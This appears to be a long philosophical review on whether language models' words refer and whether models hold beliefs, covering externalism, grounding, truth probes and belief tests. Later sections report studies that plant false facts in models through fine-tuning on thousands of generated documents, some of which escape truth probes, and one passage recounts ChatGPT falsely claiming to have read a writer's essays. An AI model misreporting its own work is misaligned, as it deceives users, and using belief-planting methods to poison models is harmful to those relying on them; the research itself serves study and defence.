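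Kripke objected that people can refer to someone while knowing almost nothing about him. If Alice's only belief about Aristotle is that he invented the telescope, she has a false belief about Aristotle rather than a true one about whoever did invent it. On Kripke's account, she refers to Aristotle because she picked up the name from a teacher, who picked it up from books, whose authors picked it up from earlier speakers, and so on back to people who knew him. She doesn't need to know anything about this chain.

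This is the best-known form of semantic externalism. Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), stress that nobody could find out what "Paris" is about by examining only the person who says "John is in Paris". Putnam added that speakers depend on living experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them calls an elm a beech, she has still said something false, because her word "beech" refers to whatever trees the experts call beeches.

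### Whether a model can join the chain

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to models by comparing a student called Luke with some ants. The ants accidentally leave a trail in the sand shaped like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The trail isn't about anyone. Luke reads the same sentence in a very short article and texts it to a friend. His message is false because the proof was Gödel's, and it can be false only if "Peano" refers to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke can't tell Peano from Gödel, but his word still refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to him.

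Suppose a model trained on the same article produces the same sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the strings of symbols in its training text have a history, and that this history can fix what a word refers to even if the word's user has no access to it. This is their reply to sceptics who say that the model has received only strings of symbols. They leave open whether a model belongs to the community of speakers, so they don't conclude that its words do refer.

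They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen for exchanging text messages. If he learned to use the screen well, most people would accept that his word "Peano" referred to Peano. The example is good evidence that isolation doesn't prevent reference, but weaker evidence about language models, because Izzy is a human being who sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" and presumably means them.

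In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch (2025) goes further than Mandelkern and Linzen, arguing that many of the names and general terms models produce refer to the same things as when people use them. He assumes that models have no mental states like ours, but holds that reference doesn't require any intention they would lack. In his view, the words inherit their reference from the training data because training preserves it. He sets aside whether the model itself refers to anything by using these words.

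Wheeler thinks this misdescribes training, which uses people's posts only as evidence about which words follow which. Someone could similarly count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without considering their content. The comparison seems unfair, because the person counting doesn't then use the word, whereas a model produces names in the sort of sentence where people used them. Wheeler also relies on ChatGPT's descriptions of how it works, but these are poor evidence because a model can produce them by repeating published accounts.

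Wheeler proposes instead that a model's words refer derivatively, through its designers' intentions. When his thermostat displays a temperature of 70.3°F, it displays a truth, even though it has no intentions, because its makers built it to do so. He and his son, both called Samuel, share an e-mail account, and each message from the bank to "Samuel" is for one of them, although nobody at the bank had either in mind. He thinks ChatGPT's sentences can likewise be true or false because its designers built it to give true answers.

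Stone and Stojnić (2026) identify a difficulty for accounts of this kind in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. Whoever wrote the bank's template decided what each part should convey, but no designer decided what "that" or "Samuel" should stand for in a particular chatbot reply. The designers' general aim may explain why a false answer counts as a failure, but it doesn't explain why "Burundi" stands for Burundi. To explain that, Wheeler seems to need something like Koch's chain.

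### What training gives a model's internal states to do

These accounts concern a model's words, but Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, also ask whether anything inside a text-only model is about the world, regardless of how people interpret it. Researchers use "grounding" for several of a word's links, including those to sights and movements, other words, a conversation partner's understanding and database entries. Each connects one representation with another, so none explains how a representation connects with a thing in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore concentrate on referential grounding, the link between a representation and what it represents. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, thinks they have not solved the problem but agrees that this link is the one that matters.

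On their account, an internal state is referentially grounded if it meets two conditions:

1. It carries information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of causes.
2. Evolution, learning or training preserved it because carrying that information was useful.

Smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it. The second condition makes misrepresentation possible. For example, some nerve cells in the visual system evolved to detect edges, so they misrepresent the scene if they fire when there is no edge.

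A model's states can meet the first condition because people who deal with the world wrote its training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière think fine-tuning can meet the second. If raters reward true answers, training preserves the states that help produce them. Hofweber and colleagues gave fine-tuning a similar role in their argument about belief, and the same doubt applies here, since Stone and Stojnić note that raters often prefer an answer that supports a user's mistaken view. Some of the surviving states may therefore track what raters like to read.

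Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about prediction alone. They point to models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game, which can develop internal states that track the position on the board because those states help predict the next move. This is persuasive for board games, where the rules settle which moves are legal, but less so for geography, where the best prediction of the text is sometimes a common mistake.

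Their account implies, surprisingly, that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. An earlier version of their paper, from 2023, illustrates this with an imaginary brain implant that records everything a person perceives and does. Scientists fit it to millions of babies and later train a network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would connect "dog" with the look and sound of dogs, but like a text-only model, it would have only the traces of people's encounters with them. So if a text-only model's states aren't about dogs, the lack of pictures and sounds can't be the whole explanation.

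### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument against this view in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages along an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never been on land, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and starts answering the messages. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus could imitate the castaways' use of "coconut" without knowing what the word meant. They also thought it would fail when asked something unfamiliar, such as how to build a coconut catapult.

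That prediction now looks wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that language models often give plausible answers to questions of this sort. But the claim about meaning doesn't depend on the prediction, since an octopus that answered every question well might still not know what a coconut was.

An externalist can accept this. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that Bender and Koller mainly ask whether a learner could discover how words are connected to things. Luke's message about Peano shows that whether the words are connected to things is a separate question. So the octopus's "coconut" might refer to coconuts even though the octopus has no idea what they are.

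### Whether words need a speaker who means them

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) accept much of externalism but deny that it helps models. They argue that a string of words has a meaning on a given occasion only if someone produces it with the right intentions, and that models have no such intentions.

In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". She thinks she has seen the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, which suggests that her intention settled which kind of bat she was talking about. They then argue more generally that any set of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, so something about the speaker must determine which one she is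 using. The intentions and beliefs that determine this needn't be conscious, and a child can have them.

They also argue that deferring to other speakers requires an intention. Kripke said that someone who receives a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. If he instead gives the name "Napoleon" to his pet aardvark, he is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. This example shows that a new intention can break a chain of reference, but it is less clear that a chain needs an intention to continue, especially where nobody has given the name a new use.

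If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a chatbot's answers have only what they call "ersatz meaning". When a user asks which mammals can fly and gets an answer about bats, the user treats it as if a competent speaker had written it. This pretence is useful, and people often learn something true from it, but on their view the answer is, strictly speaking, neither true nor false.

Stone and Stojnić present the dispute as three claims that can't all be true:

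1. What chatbots produce is meaningful.
2. It is meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give up the first claim. According to Stone and Stojnić, Cappelen and Dever now reject the third and regard ChatGPT as a full linguistic agent. Stone and Stojnić reject the second because they think it is false even of people. A speaker who means to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat" by mistake, but the word she produces is still "bat". Or suppose a doctor sends a nurse a message meant for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm". If the nurse tests a patient at four, she can fairly claim to have followed his instructions, and it would be bizarre to tell her the message had no meaning.

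They conclude that meaning is a "low bar": words need conventional forms, the right causal history and a suitable place in a conversation, but they don't need a mind to produce them on each occasion. Slips and misdirected messages do show that words can mean something their speaker didn't intend. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the people in both examples have plenty of intentions, and their words go wrong only occasionally. The examples don't show that words could keep their meaning if nobody who produced them ever intended anything. But a language model isn't such an extreme case, because people do intend things when they use the words in its training text.

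Part of the disagreement is about how models work. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the word means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. This is true when the word enters the network, but Stone and Stojnić explain that the network then recalculates the vector using the surrounding words, and that training makes the vectors for "racket" differ depending on whether the text is about tennis or noise. So a model represents the two uses differently, although this doesn't amount to an intention.

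Stone and Stojnić also argue that criticising chatbots' sentences requires treating them as meaningful. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg gave ChatGPT links to her essays and asked which she should send to a literary agent. It praised the essays and produced the sentence "I am actually reading them—every word", although it had not retrieved the text. People rightly object that this was false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that it was false only under the meaning readers gave it, which is clumsier but allows much the same criticism. In either case, Guinzburg found the mistake because she knew what she had written.

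### What the words alone leave uncertain

Some researchers have tried to prove limits on what anyone could recover from text. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) describes a result that William Merrill and colleagues proved in 2021. For some languages in which an expression's denotation depends on context, even a perfect learner with unlimited text and some extra semantic information could not work out which expressions denote the same thing. English has many context-dependent expressions, such as "here" and "the president", but the result doesn't establish how often a learner of English would go wrong.

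Cheng and Cotterell study what a speaker intends to convey on a particular occasion. Suppose Alice finds a note from Bob that reads "Meet me there". If they have just been talking about the station, she knows where to go. A stranger who finds the note may have four equally likely places to choose from, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Writing M for the intended meaning, U for the utterance and C for the context, they divide the uncertainty into two parts:

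H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The left side is the stranger's uncertainty given only the words. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain even with the context, which is zero for Alice. The second term is the information the context adds to the words, here 2 bits.

Their first theorem covers cases with a finite number K of possible meanings. If p is the probability of recovering the right one from the words, or from anything computed from the words, then

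p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] ÷ log₂(K − 1)

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. For the note, K is 4 and H(M | U) is 2, and the highest value of p that satisfies the inequality is 0.25. The stranger can do no better than guess, and no amount of training on other texts would help a model that saw only those three words.

The second theorem covers meanings that vary continuously, such as shades of colour, and limits how often a guess can come within a distance ε of the intended meaning. Cheng and Cotterell choose as many reference points as will fit at least 2ε apart and replace each meaning with the nearest one, so that a version of the first inequality applies. This works if the intended meaning is itself a reference point, but if it lies almost halfway between two, a guess can be well within ε of it and still be closest to the wrong point. The theorem therefore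 seems to need a further assumption about where the meanings lie.

Their main test of the first theorem used about 905,000 short utterances from Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, and they did so in about 20 per cent of these utterances. A simple rule, which took the pronoun from the sentence if there was one and otherwise guessed "I", was right 85 per cent of the time. Programs that used language models' internal activations did little better than the rule and stayed below the estimated ceiling on accuracy of about 93 per cent. Models that had also been trained on images did no better, presumably because they too received only the utterance.

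The theorems assume that speaker and listener share a context and that the message goes one way, so the listener can't ask "Where?". That context includes the earlier conversation, which a chatbot can read, so a limit on what it could recover from "Meet me there" alone may not apply. A person who sees only the note faces the same limit.

The theorems allow any method of getting from words to meanings, including one devised by someone who already speaks the language. The limit they set depends on how ambiguous the words are to such a person. If every sentence had exactly one meaning, H(M | U) would be zero and the theorems would set no limit, but a learner who had only text might still be unable to discover what the words stood for.

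### The same text about different countries

A small example shows why. Imagine a community that uses the words of English but gives three of the four expressions below a different meaning:

| Expression | In English | In the other language |
|---|---|---|
| "Burundi" | Burundi | Uganda |
| "Rwanda" | Rwanda | Rwanda |
| "Uganda" | Uganda | Burundi |
| "is south of" | is south of | is north of |

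"Burundi is south of Rwanda" is true in English. In the other language it means that Uganda is north of Rwanda, which is also true. "Uganda is south of Rwanda" is false in English, and it is also false in the other language, where it means that Burundi is north of Rwanda. Every sentence that places one of the three countries south of another is either true in both languages or false in both.

The trick also works for larger vocabularies. Let π be any permutation of the objects. A name that stood for x now stands for π(x), and a relation word now applies to π(x) and π(y) exactly when it used to apply to x and y. Every sentence built from these names and relation words keeps its truth value, and every inference between such sentences remains valid or invalid as before. Putnam made a general argument of this kind famous.

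If the members of this community knew and misremembered the same sentences as English speakers, they could write an identical corpus. The same training procedure, with the same random choices, would then produce the same model. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a similar case, a language they call English*, to argue that models respond to statistical patterns that accompany meaning, not to meaning itself.

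The example shows that relations between words can't by themselves determine what the words are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière draw the same conclusion from experiments in which models' internal representations of colours or places partly match the structure of the real colours or places. Such a match is useful, but it can't determine what the representations are about, because it is too easy to find other things with the same structure.

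Externalists can accept this and say that "Burundi" refers to Burundi in a model trained on English because English-speaking travellers went to Burundi, and to Uganda in the identical model trained on the other corpus because its authors went to Uganda. Putnam's Twin Earth works the same way. On a planet just like Earth except that a different liquid fills its rivers, people use "water" for that liquid, even if nobody on either planet knows any chemistry. But if the two models are identical, whatever makes their words refer to different countries lies entirely outside them.

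### True or false without a way of telling

The externalist case gives good reason to doubt that a text-only model's words are empty. Davidson would still require more direct contact with the world for the most basic words, but a name like "Burundi" is a good candidate for inherited reference. If the name refers, a sentence such as "Burundi is south of Rwanda" can be true when a model produces it, whether or not the model means anything by it.

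This does not supply the criterion of truth that Shanahan said was missing. Alice's use of "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle, but to find out that he didn't invent the telescope, she has to open a book or ask someone. Luke's message is both meaningful and false because it is about Peano, and he won't learn of his mistake from the history of the name. People rarely notice that referring and checking are different because they can usually do both. Reynolds separates them when he distinguishes having content from being able to detect a new error. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account also separates them, since an animal's alarm can represent a predator even if most of its alarms are false.

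Besides reference, training text arguably passes on what its authors found when they looked, which is why models get so much right. An author who drove across the border had checked the sentence he wrote, but a model can combine it with thousands of others into a new sentence that nobody has checked. The new sentence may be false even if every sentence in the training text was true.

True sentences can also become false. In early 2019 Burundi moved its political capital from Bujumbura to Gitega. A text-only model trained in 2018 might have produced the sentence "Bujumbura is the political capital of Burundi" before and after the move. On Koch's view, the names would have referred to the same city and country each time, and the sentence would have gone from true to false without any change in the model.

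## The view that beliefs are coherent and accurate internal states, and how it has been tested

Suppose someone asks a chatbot built on that 2018 model to plan a visit to Burundi's government offices, and it suggests a hotel in Bujumbura. When the user adds that he is already in Gitega, it explains how to get from there to Bujumbura. Anyone who assumes the chatbot believes Bujumbura is the capital can predict both replies and many others it hasn't given yet.

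Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if attributing the belief makes good sense of what the system does. Smolin and Wilder quote a more exact version by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, in which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. This condition mentions neither senses nor other speakers. The chatbot could therefore believe that Bujumbura is Burundi's capital, even though it has had no contact with the country and the belief is out of date.

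### What interpretationists take from Davidson

Much of the method comes from Davidson's own account of interpretation. An interpreter has to work out what a speaker means and believes at the same time, so she starts by assuming that the speaker is right about most simple matters and that his beliefs fit together. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Herrmann and Levinstein use it to describe what a belief in a language model would have to be like. They point out that an interpreter applies charity first to obvious questions, such as whether there are chairs in the room, rather than to questions about monetary policy.

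But Smith and his interpreter are both in the room with the chairs. Someone interpreting a text-only model shares no scene with it, so she asks about settled facts, such as whether Paris is the capital of France. She also assumes that the model's words have their usual English meanings, whereas Davidson's interpreter has to find out what the speaker's words mean. Interpretationists about language models thus keep Davidson's assumptions of truth and coherence but drop the shared world that he thought gave the beliefs their content.

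To predict what the chatbot will tell the traveller in Gitega, it helps to know what the chatbot itself treats as true. One could object that the chatbot is like Davidson's heat-seeking missile, whose designers' beliefs explain what it does. The people who wrote the training text believed that Bujumbura was the capital, and perhaps their beliefs explain the chatbot's replies. This explanation works well for the bare sentence "Bujumbura is the capital of Burundi", but it is less helpful for the traveller, because possibly nobody had ever written about his situation.

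In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argued that language models have internal representations of the world on all the main philosophical theories of representation, and they rejected the objection that a mind needs senses. But having beliefs and desires also involves stable dispositions to act on them. They found the evidence that models have such dispositions inconclusive, though models' behaviour in simple strategic games gave some support. A chatbot that recommends Bujumbura to one user and Gitega to the next would be hard to interpret as believing either to be the capital of Burundi.

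### Four criteria for a belief inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that a language model's behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs. If Alice would rather have a dollar if it rains than if it snows, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. A language model can't receive a dollar, and it's unclear whether it would care about one. But researchers can read and change any number inside a model, which they can't do with Alice. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less probable. They consider such a state belief-like to the degree that it meets four criteria.

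| Criterion | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right on settled questions that the model should be able to answer | It marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true |
| Coherence | The state respects logic and doesn't change with the wording | It gives "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" the same value |
| Uniformity | One method of reading the state works for every subject | A method that works for the locations of cities also works for the sizes of numbers |
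| Use | The model relies on the state in producing its output | Altering the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" makes the model's advice about rain worse |

Herrmann and Levinstein considered replacing accuracy with reasonableness, so that a model could qualify by believing what its evidence supported. Since developers control the training text, they could deceive a model into beliefs that were reasonable but very inaccurate. Herrmann and Levinstein chose accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs would help to explain why a model performs well. The choice is practical, but it ignores how the model came to be accurate, so a model can meet the criterion just because most people who write about France know its capital.

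Hofweber and colleagues argue that norms of coherence apply to some language models and not to others, just as they had argued about belief. If Alice believes both that Burundi is south of Rwanda and that it is north of Rwanda, she has made a mistake. But a pretrained model that continues a careful author's text with one claim and a careless author's text with the other is doing what it was trained to do.

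Herrmann and Levinstein can partly avoid this dispute. If the readings for "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" differed widely, we couldn't say what the model believed about the two numbers. Incoherence would then be a reason not to attribute a belief, whether or not it was also a fault in the model.

### Sixteen answers from one number

Smolin and Wilder returned to behaviour in September 2026. They reasoned that if a model has a degree of belief about something, this one quantity should show up in all its answers on the subject, however they word the question. They tested nine models in three domains, with 500 cases in each:

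- A patient's details, with the question whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- The transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles try to identify the werewolves, with the question whether a certain player is one.
- The description of a social science experiment, with the question which of two conditions gave the higher average result.

Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Three asked how likely something was, as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as a choice among ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these formed matched sets. For instance, one prompt told the model to recommend screening if the probability of disease was at least 20 per cent. Another offered a bet that gained four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. A third stated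 that missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. Someone who only wants the best expected result should screen the patient or take the bet in response to all three prompts once the probability of disease exceeds 20 per cent.

Smolin and Wilder represented the degree of belief in each case by a number z between 0 and 1. For a decision, they assumed that

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z)

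Here a = 1 means that the model takes the action, and logit(p) is log(p ÷ (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The researchers fitted α and β separately for each prompt, with β always positive, so that a higher z makes action more likely. For example, with α = 2.77 and β = 2, a model recommends screening half the time when z is 0.2, about 88 per cent of the time when z is 0.4 and about 16 per cent of the time when z is 0.1. The researchers assumed that the model's numerical estimates scatter around z itself, which fixes the scale of z.

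For cases they hadn't used for fitting, they then inferred z from a model's three statements of probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions. For the best models, the single numerical estimate alone achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

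Weaker models were also more sensitive to wording, often requiring a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision about screening. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models. When fitted on two domains and two of the three wordings, the researchers' formula still accurately predicted the strongest models' decisions in the remaining domain and wording.

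This is good evidence that attributing degrees of belief to the strongest models is useful, but it may not persuade someone who isn't already an interpretationist. A kidney disease calculator that used one risk score to control 16 displays would pass the medical part of the test perfectly, yet few people would say it believed anything about the patient. The models have much greater range than the calculator, since one formula covers patients, werewolves and experiments. Davidson thought a believer needs a rich range of behaviour, so this difference gives some support to attributing beliefs to the models.

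However, coherent answers can be wrong. If z is 0.05 for a patient who does have kidney disease, all 16 answers may fit together perfectly and still mislead the doctor. She would need a blood test to discover the error.

The experiment also can't settle whether training on text alone would be enough to produce coherence. The models received the cases as text, but some of them, such as those in the Gemma 3 family, also accept images. All nine follow instructions, so they have had training beyond predicting human text. Training on images or this further training might have contributed to their coherence.

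In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder asked whether a model's beliefs belong to the network or to a particular conversation. They had two models write five separate passages of reasoning about the same case, then took five probability estimates after each passage. About half the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which passage preceded them. This suggests that some of what we would call the model's beliefs belong to the network, while others belong to a conversation and may end with it.

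### How a truth probe works

Researchers who look inside a model usually use a truth probe, a simple classifier separate from the model. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates it at every layer of the network. One common way of making a probe has three steps:

1. Run many true and false statements through the model and record the activations at the end of each statement.
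2. Average the activations for the true statements, do the same for the false ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result, θ, is the direction in which true statements tend to differ from false ones.
3. For a new statement with activations **x**, multiply the matching numbers in θ and **x**, add up the products to get θ · **x**, and convert the total into a probability with p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−θ·**x**)).

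Suppose there were only two activations instead of thousands, their overall average was zero, and true statements averaged (1, 0.5) and false ones (−1, −0.5). Then θ is (2, 1). For a new statement at (0.5, 0.2), θ · **x** is 1.2 and the probe gives a probability of about 0.77. The probe receives only the model's activations, not the statement itself. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim.

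Early results were encouraging. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues trained probes without labelling any statement as true, relying on the consistency between a statement and its negation. The following year, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on labelled statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". But when Levinstein and Herrmann tried both methods on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", neither worked reliably, so the probes had not detected truth. On one set of common facts, the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's method fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the training data included other negated sentences.

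Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then used simpler and less controversial statements and found probes that worked well across several sets of statements. Shifting a model's activations along the direction they had found made the model more likely to call a false statement true, which is evidence for use, the fourth criterion. But the best direction for statements such as "The city is in France" differed from the best direction for "The city is not in France", which counts against uniformity.

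Better data won't solve the deeper problem that truth coincides with other properties in any practical set of test statements. Researchers need statements whose truth is settled, and these are also the ones that most educated people accept and anyone can look up online. A probe that detects what most authors accept would therefore pass the same tests as one that detects truth. A text-only model may not itself distinguish the two. If widely repeated sentences are usually true, the model could predict text well by representing how widely writers accept a claim, and its training might never require it to represent truth separately.

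### Truth readings that depend on context and training

A believer should revise a belief when she learns something relevant to it, and otherwise keep it. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether probe readings behave this way. They told a model that it was looking at a picture, which they described as showing four children playing in some water, and took a reading for the statement that the children were wet. They compared this with the readings when they omitted the description, called it incorrect, replaced it with an unrelated one or replaced its contents with random characters.

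The relevant description generally affected the reading, as it should, but unrelated descriptions and even random characters often did too, and some readings moved the wrong way. Schouten and colleagues also shifted the activations for the first statement along the supposed truth direction, which changed the reading for the second. So the direction seems to play a part in the model's inferences, as the criterion of use requires, although it doesn't isolate truth very well. The models were small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and are now old, so current models may not show exactly the same pattern of errors.

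Training can also cause signs of belief that usually agree to diverge. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a more recent model, Qwen3.6-27B, on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. Afterwards, it gave similarly wrong answers to new questions, but when it was offered a choice of answers, it still gave the true one a higher probability. A truth probe was less able to distinguish the wrong answers from true ones than before the fine-tuning, and this effect was larger when the training answers were more absurd.

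It isn't obvious what this model believes. If its choices between answers reveal its beliefs, it has only learned to say things it doesn't believe, but if what it writes freely reveals them, its beliefs have changed. Someone who holds that beliefs are whatever best explains behaviour can accept that there is no definite answer, as there sometimes isn't with people who deceive themselves. But the example shows that it is risky to rely on any one measure.

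### Planting false facts

If a model has only text to go on, false text should give it false beliefs. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to give a model false beliefs in this way. They invented 24 false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). For each one, they used an AI system to write 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a text-only model, on these documents together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

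The researchers tested how firmly the model held the planted facts, and their tests resemble the four criteria. To see whether the model applied the false baking temperature, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. To see whether it would abandon the fact, they either told it that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, or had another model argue against the fact for four turns. They also used two kinds of truth probe. The stricter kind, which they tried on a smaller Llama model, searched for any direction that could separate the planted falsehoods from truths.

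| False fact | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually took hold, and the stricter probe couldn't detect it |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually took hold, and three out of five escaped the stricter probe |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually survived challenges, but the stricter probe detected it |
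| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under challenge, and even an ordinary probe often marked it as false |

The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text that stated the law. The model didn't usually reject more plausible falsehoods in this way, and often defended them against an opponent by citing details from the invented documents. Putting a false fact in the prompt was much less effective, because the model tended to abandon it under pressure.

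More reasoning hardly helped. When Slocum and colleagues encouraged another model, Qwen3-32B, to reason critically for up to about 1,200 tokens, it changed its position in no more than 10 per cent of cases. In one case it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. A baker with the same false belief could reason just as badly, but she would discover her mistake when the cake burned.

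For the model, the only resistance to the false claims came from other text. Training on the documents instilled a false answer more successfully when the model had already considered that answer more probable. The inverse cube law conflicted with what the model had learned about planets and falling objects, while almost nothing in its earlier training contradicted the story about Indonesia. Text can therefore serve as a check on other text, as when the scholar in the windowless library checks one gazetteer against others. The check is weak for isolated or recent facts, because little other text bears on them.

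The scholar would also consider who wrote each book, but Slocum and colleagues found that it made little difference whether the training documents cited real and respected institutions, invented ones or none at all. It mattered that the documents were clear and consistent with each other. Putting a notice at the top of every document, saying that its purpose was to make language models believe something false, weakened the effect of training only for obvious errors. The model could easily recognise such a document as false when asked, but training on it still planted the false claim.

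The model differs strikingly from the scholar here, though perhaps not in how it reads. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters directly, whatever the model would conclude about the document if it could assess it. If a surgeon could write memories into the scholar's brain, the scholar might also believe things she would have rejected on the page. The experiment does show that being able to judge a text doesn't stop a model from learning what the text states. A text-only model that learns a new falsehood in training has no later encounter with the world in which to discover the error.

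Slocum and colleagues kept the model from adopting the falsehoods by training it on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that the false facts were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted them. In a related experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on false versions of 12 facts from recent news. For each false version, they compared texts that came from a bare instruction to assert it with texts that came from a coherent story in which it was true. Both sets led the models to assert the falsehood, but the story-based texts more often led a truth probe to rank the false version above the true one, which suggests that they had changed more than what the models said.

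A planted belief can be temporary. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a small model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact in a marked slot in the prompt. When they put a new false fact in the slot, the model often acted on it without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions it did so 9 per cent of the time before this training, 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000.

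They also looked at the model's activations for signs of words such as "false" and "wrong". The original model showed these signs when dealing with a false fact, while the trained one mostly didn't. But the trained model's new opinions were easier to overturn with pushback than facts planted one at a time by fine-tuning, especially if the opinions contradicted basic knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger say that by "believes" they mean "behaves as if it believes". A person who can take up and drop an assumption on request is usually supposing it for the sake of argument, not believing it. By that standard, the filled slot gives the model something closer to a supposition than a belief, even if the model shows no internal sign of doubt.

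### Whether models grasp that a belief can be false

All these tests are meant to determine whether a model has beliefs. Davidson thought that a believer must also understand that a belief may be false, as a man does when he expects a coin in his pocket and is surprised to find none. Researchers have tested something close to this by asking models about other people's mistaken beliefs.

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, asked fifteen models about beliefs, knowledge and facts. In the simplest kind of question, a user says that she believes something, for example that Uganda is south of Rwanda, and then asks whether she believes it. The answer is yes, but the models confirmed false beliefs only 54.4 per cent of the time, against 92.1 per cent for true ones. When the false belief was someone else's, they confirmed it 80.7 per cent of the time.

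The published version of the study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. When the speaker's belief was false, accuracy fell from 98.2 per cent to 64.4 per cent for GPT-4o and from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent for DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons before it answers. Ignorance of the facts can't be the main reason, because the newest models, according to a report on the study by Science Media Centre Spain, were over 90 per cent reliable on direct questions about what was true.

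These failures seem to count against the claim that models understand belief, but they could also result from training. Developers train chatbots to correct users' mistakes, and a chatbot with a strong tendency to do so may answer the question about Uganda instead of the question about the user. The better results for other people's beliefs fit this explanation, since there is less reason to correct someone who isn't present. But a person who understood the question could do both by saying, "Yes, you do, but you're wrong". A correct answer wouldn't prove much either, because a program could get it right by checking whether the same words occur twice.

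False-belief stories are harder to answer by matching words. In the best known, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Someone who understands that beliefs can be false will predict that Sally will look in the basket when she returns. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that reasoning models including GPT-5 scored perfectly on this story and two variations. The paper acknowledges that this alone is weak evidence, because the story is famous and the variations keep its structure.

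Newer models have also done well on less familiar material. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) examines whether models can bring about beliefs in others by planning and acting. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points higher than the human participants, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't differ significantly from them. The older Claude 3.5 Haiku scored about 55 points lower than the humans. The earlier failures therefore can't be due to a general inability of language models to handle false beliefs.

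Some evidence also comes from inside models. Schouten and colleagues describe how Zhu and colleagues gave models short stories in which a character may be mistaken. Probes could read from the activations both what the character believed and what was true in the story. Changing the activations along the directions the probes had found improved the models' answers. The models therefore seem to distinguish what a character believes from what is true and to use that distinction, which is much of what the concept of belief involves.

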